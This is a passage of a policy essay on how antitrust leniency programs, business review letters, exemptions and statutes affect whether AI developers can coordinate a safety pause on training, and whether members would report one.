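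Suppose one of four AI developers reports their private pause only to the European Commission, which inspects the other three a few months later. Each of those three can then apply for first-in status in Washington, London, Tokyo and Seoul, and the developer that reported the pause may be second or even fourth in each place. Its lawyers would foresee this and contact all the authorities on the same day. Authorities generally need an applicant's consent to share what it has told them, but applicants in international cases usually give it so that the authorities can coordinate the timing of their inspections.

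In the United States, unlike an ordinary cartel member, the developer may believe that the pause was at most a civil matter. Asking for a marker would invite the Antitrust Division to look at it as a crime, but if the developer doesn't ask, any of three rivals still could. Many lawyers would probably file for the marker and withdraw it later if they did not need it.

Foreign law can thus make leniency a threat to a pause when American law alone would not. Suppose that after a report the chance of an American conviction is only 5 percent and the chance of a European fine is 30 percent, and that a developer would lose 20 from either. If its rival reports, a developer that stays silent expects to lose 1 in the United States. It would lose 3 by reporting, so American law alone gives it no reason to race to report. Europe adds an expected loss of 6, which brings the total to 7, so the fear that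 its rival will report can now give the developer a reason to report first.

The Commission also requires an applicant to end its part in the cartel immediately, unless it asks the applicant to continue for a while to protect the inspections. A member of a price cartel can comply by setting its own prices in Europe, though the cartel may continue in Asia. A limit on training can't be divided by region, so a developer that stopped coordinating to comply with the Commission would have to stop everywhere. It could still choose to limit its training, but the other developers would no longer have its promise to do so.

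## How the design of a pause changes the incentive to report

The stability of a pause may depend less on leniency itself than on what the members promise and who else knows about it. If four developers sign a secret contract, each holds evidence that prosecutors would want, so a leniency program could break up the pause. The same program might not affect a pause in which four developers separately obey a statute, because they would have nothing to report.

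Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model fails stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other developers are told of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, all the developers refrain from publishing related research, study the dangerous ability and add safeguards. They resume only when they reach set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange this: voluntary pausing, a pausing agreement, a common auditor and a legal requirement.

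### Four forms of pause

In voluntary pausing, developers make no commitments and pause only because the public expects them to. A developer that wanted to report the pause would have no agreement to describe, and could at most offer evidence of private conversations in which executives seemed to reach an understanding. Leniency programs therefore threaten this form of pause less than any other. But only public pressure keeps developers from resuming, so this is also the form they would be most tempted to abandon for commercial gain.

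A voluntary promise can turn into an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept the help. Once it did, there would be an agreement that either company could report.

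In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with one another to have a third party test their models, to notify the other members of any failure, and to pause. If the contract is private, a member could give prosecutors the text, the test results and the notices, which would prove most of their case. In return, the member could escape prosecution and limit its civil damages if prosecutors regarded the pause as a crime.

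With a common auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, promising to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor says that another developer's model has failed. A court might still find that the developers conspired, even though they never have to speak to one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had conspired, without direct evidence that they had talked to each other. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would at least give developers a plausible argument for the rule of reason.

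A common auditor would also be better placed to report than any one developer, because it would have every developer's contract and the notices each had received. It might also fear punishment. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the European Union's highest court upheld fines on a consultancy that had organized cartel meetings but didn't sell the products. To avoid a similar fine, an auditor might apply for leniency itself, and its staff could seek whistleblower rewards. In the United States, an auditor that had designed the scheme might be ineligible for leniency as its originator.

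Developers could avoid much of this risk by dropping the promise to pause when a rival fails a test. Each company could let in the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed, publish their findings and decide for itself what to do next. But a dangerous result at one company would no longer oblige the others to stop.

If the law requires the pause, developers have no agreement among themselves to report to antitrust authorities. They could still report a rival for secretly training a forbidden model, but they would report it to the regulator that enforces the pause. A company that wanted to hold back its rivals would therefore help enforce the pause, whereas under a private agreement the same motive could lead it to report the agreement and end the pause.

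| Form of pause | What the developers agree | Who knows | What a reporting developer could offer | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing | The public | At most, private talks that suggest a hidden agreement | Nothing, unless those talks amount to a crime |
| Pausing agreement | To test, notify one another and pause | The members and the tester, and the public if the members publish it | If private, nearly the whole case; if public, mainly evidence of motive | Freedom from prosecution and lower damages, if the pause is a crime |
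| Common auditor | Each promises the auditor to pause if any member's model fails | The auditor knows everything, and each developer knows its own part | Its own contract and the notices it received | The same, if its evidence is good enough |
| Legal requirement | Nothing | The public | Proof that a rival is breaking the law | No leniency, but the rival may have to stop |

### Why an effective pause produces more evidence

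Felstead warns that an effective pause creates proof that it exists, and this applies most strongly to the pausing agreement. If four developers each failed a test twice a year and notified the other three every time, they would send 24 notices a year, each a dated record of which company asked its competitors to stop work and why. Inspectors would add logs of computing power, and a procedure for punishing cheats would add a file on every dispute.

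The members need these records because without them a cheat could gain a long head start. In the two-developer example, if inspections exposed a cheat after three months instead of a year, leaving and reporting with full leniency would be worth 32 instead of 38, below the 37.1 from staying. But if the records also raised the yearly chance of punishment from 10 percent to more than about 17 percent, staying would be worth less than 32 and the pause would break. Inspections could therefore strengthen or weaken the pause, depending on whether they do more to catch cheats or to help prosecutors.

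Members could avoid this conflict if their records no longer added to their legal risk. They could try to achieve that by publishing the terms, asking the Justice Department for its view, involving the government or persuading Congress to act.

### Publishing every term

Publishing the terms of a pause prevents Type A leniency for those terms and leaves an insider with less information to offer enforcers. To get the full benefit, members would have to publish their working rules as well as the main promise, because someone could still report any rules kept private.

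However, members should not publish everything they know about one another. Felstead warns that competitors who exchange projected release dates or pricing plans may compete less, even without a formal agreement. A notice that a model has failed a test could reveal roughly when its developer had hoped to release it. Members could reduce this problem by having the auditor announce the dangerous ability but not the developer's schedule.

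Publication, like a notice in the British Gazette, would also help private plaintiffs and foreign authorities prove an agreement. It therefore protects members from one another better than from outsiders.

### Asking the Justice Department in advance

Under the Antitrust Division's business review procedure, companies describe what they propose to do and ask whether the Division would object. The Division usually replies that it has no present intention to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue if the companies go ahead. An article on ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, recommended the procedure for a coalition of AI companies. Several antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also favored it, and one stressed that the Division would have to answer promptly.

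A favorable business review letter would remove most of the fear that drives companies to seek leniency. According to the federal regulation on business reviews, the Division has never prosecuted a company after such a letter if the company had made a full and truthful disclosure. The developers would also have disclosed the terms to the Division in their request, so no member could later get Type A leniency by reporting them. A member could still report anything left out of the request, and the developers would lose the letter's protection because of the omission.

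Felstead cautions that a letter states only the Division's present intention, which a federal court has refused to equate with future immunity. That intention could change quickly. In April 2026, the Division's acting head, Omeed Assefi, was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September, Woodward was in charge of the Division.

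A letter also does not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or foreign authorities. Mondaq suggests that American courts might still find agency guidance persuasive, which would help the developers in a suit like *Buist v. Anthropic*.

Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided the procedure because the Division could decline to state its intentions, leaving them more uncertain and afraid of an investigation. Woodward said on 17 September that no laboratory had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By then, OpenAI had been working with competitors for weeks. Developers would do better to ask early, because the procedure covers only proposed conduct and a letter could not excuse a joint pause that had already run for months.

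### Bringing in the government

Officials could also attend the developers' meetings and help them settle the terms. Holland & Knight reports that Amodei suggested either this kind of mediation or a waiver, which differ greatly in law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their price-fixing program. The Supreme Court held that such knowledge and tolerance would not have given the companies immunity.

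Informal mediation would still make a criminal case awkward, since the government's own officials would be witnesses to the alleged crime. Members would also have little to report about any meeting that officials attended. But private plaintiffs could sue anyway, and the officials' notes might help their case.

Formal supervision could protect the members much better. Felstead mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defense. Companies that carry out an approved agreement get a defense against both civil and criminal antitrust cases. A pause might qualify if it kept dangerous hacking tools from spreading. But an administration that mainly wanted to stay ahead of China might regard a pause as harmful to national defense. The antitrust defense also would not bind the European Commission.

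### Changing the law

Congress could give developers a defense without requiring them to pause. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have introduced a bill that would do this for some cooperation on AI security. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), developers would have to collaborate in good faith and only to address a covered security risk. The one-pager's main example is foreign companies that copy American models by training on their answers. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, reports that the bill would also cover limited delays if the developers gave written notice to the head of the Antitrust Division. The notices would not be public, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the security risks.

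A similar amendment, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would require a notice to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. It would make the exemption an affirmative defense, so a company would have to show that it qualified.

Under such a law, members would have a narrower range of information to report, but it would still be valuable. Because the defense depends on good faith, an insider could defeat it with messages showing that executives wanted the delay to protect their profits. This risk would fall mainly on members of a sham pause, who would still have to worry about being reported by one another. But the law would probably not protect every honest pause. A two-month delay to repair a known weakness fits the bill's purpose much better than a six-month halt to all large training runs.

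Felstead has proposed a different change, to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. For joint research ventures, that law guarantees the rule of reason and lets companies that notify the government limit their damages to actual losses. Its protections do not cover agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for temporary, reviewable safety pauses. The exception would remove most of the reason to seek leniency, because the Division prosecutes only per se offenses. In the earlier example of a $1 billion loss, it would also cut potential damages from $3 billion to $1 billion.

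Congress has at least considered an exemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill earlier that year. Schnabel and Crane argue for such legislation in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Most of the Chamber's experts preferred agency guidance, partly because technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete.

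A statutory duty to pause would do the most to remove the incentive to report, because developers that obey a binding command are not conspiring. Current proposals are narrower. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The bill was still changing at the end of November, when one of its sponsors was adding audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Anthropic has circulated a draft under which a federal judge could suspend a model that posed an imminent threat to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. An order against one company's model would not oblige its rivals to stop. If the rivals agreed among themselves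 to pause too, they would still have an agreement to report.

The difference between permitting a pause and requiring one also matters abroad. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), American exporters told the EU's highest court that American law exempted their export association. The court replied that American law allowed the association but did not require it, so the exporters could have obeyed both legal systems. The court would probably treat an American exemption for a pause the same way. A statute that required the pause might be a stronger defense, because a developer could not resume training without breaking American law.

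### Promising not to report

Members might write into their contract that nobody may report the pause to an authority. The clause would probably fail if the pause were a crime, because no court would enforce a promise to conceal one. Members would have less need of the clause if the pause were lawful, since a report to prosecutors would then do much less harm.

Members could try to avoid the courts by each depositing $1 billion with a third party and agreeing to forfeit it if they reported. But to enforce this, the other members would have to know who had reported, and the Division keeps applicants' identities confidential. By the time they found out, prosecutors might already have the deposit agreement as evidence.

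In court, the clause would be evidence that the members expected prosecutors to object, which would undermine any claim that they believed the pause was lawful. It could also be a separate crime, because federal law forbids corruptly persuading another person to withhold information about a possible federal offense from investigators. A developer that insisted on silence could damage its own chance of leniency, as it could with non-disclosure agreements for employees.

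A milder clause might require members to warn one another before speaking to an authority. This could easily backfire, since a warning from one developer would prompt the other three to call the Division immediately. The warning could also give someone time to destroy evidence.

Members could more safely reduce the race to settle private suits by signing a judgment-sharing agreement, as antitrust defendants sometimes do. Each member would accept a fixed share of any damages, so a developer that settled early would gain less at the others' expense. Courts have generally tolerated these agreements, but one signed before anybody had sued would raise awkward questions about what the members expected. It also would not affect criminal leniency.

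### Commercial gain compared with legal exposure

The largest American antitrust fine for one company is $925 million, which Citicorp agreed to pay in 2015 for its part in manipulating currency prices. If a pause cost subscribers $1 billion, courts could exceed the usual $100 million maximum and impose a fine of up to $2 billion, but at trial prosecutors would have to prove the loss to a jury.

Even the record fine of $925 million is small beside the developers' revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in the amount of the fine in about five days. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual figure near $70 billion in September. Both companies have enormous costs, but investors may care more about growth than profit. Both had filed for stock market listings at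 valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic. One percent of $1 trillion is $10 billion, more than ten times the record fine.

Suppose a developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue could leave a pause and release a better model six months before its rivals, raising its revenue by 5 percent, or $3.25 billion, for a year. If it saw a 10 percent chance of a $925 million fine, leniency would save it an expected $92.5 million, less than 3 percent of the extra revenue. Costs would reduce the gain, but the developer would probably leave with or without a leniency program. Leniency would have more effect on whether it reported the pause afterward, and would matter most to executives who feared prison.

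A developer would gain less from leaving the pause if customers avoided models that its rivals considered dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will not buy unsafe products. That may hold for failures that customers can see, but it is less convincing for a system that a developer uses internally to design its successor, because the developer could profit from faster research before any customer saw the result.

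Commercial temptation also varies with the form of the pause. Under a voluntary pause, a developer can resume whenever it chooses and risks only its reputation. A contract or an auditor makes secret cheating harder but cannot force a developer to stay if no court will enforce the promise. A statute can penalize leaving, and lawmakers could set the penalties high enough to outweigh the gain. A statute is therefore the only one of the four forms that can counter both the incentive to report and the incentive to leave.

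### How legal fear could prevent a pause

Legal fear could stop a pause from forming even if fines are small beside revenue, because a developer deciding whether to join compares its legal risk with its own benefit from joining. That benefit may be modest, since most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to people outside the company, while the company would bear its own legal risk. That risk goes well beyond an American fine and could include treble damages, a European fine in the billions and prison for the executives who signed. A developer that declines to join faces none of these penalties.

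Lawyers may advise a company against joining a pause even if they don't expect a prosecution. A March 2026 Lawfare article argued that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter risk-averse companies. Felstead thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause even if the developers solve the verification problem.

A pause is especially vulnerable at this stage because several developers have to agree at once. Suppose it needs four, and each has a 70 percent chance of getting its lawyers' approval. If the decisions were independent, there would be only a 24 percent chance that all four got approval. Clear guidance that raised each developer's chance to 90 percent would raise the overall chance to about 66 percent. But the lawyers would read the same cases and probably reach similar conclusions, so the overall chance would be closer to a single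 developer's. Even then, the most cautious legal department could keep the others from starting.

Some of this deterrence is useful. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The risk that a partner will report them in exchange for leniency should most deter developers that plan to hide something, because they have the most to lose. But an honest pause may also need private discussions, and a cautious lawyer cannot be sure how prosecutors would later interpret them.

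Fear of antitrust liability has not stopped developers from talking to each other. OpenAI, for example, spent weeks working with two competitors on safety. But such work is much easier to defend legally than a signed limit on training, so it is weak evidence that the developers' lawyers would approve a pause.
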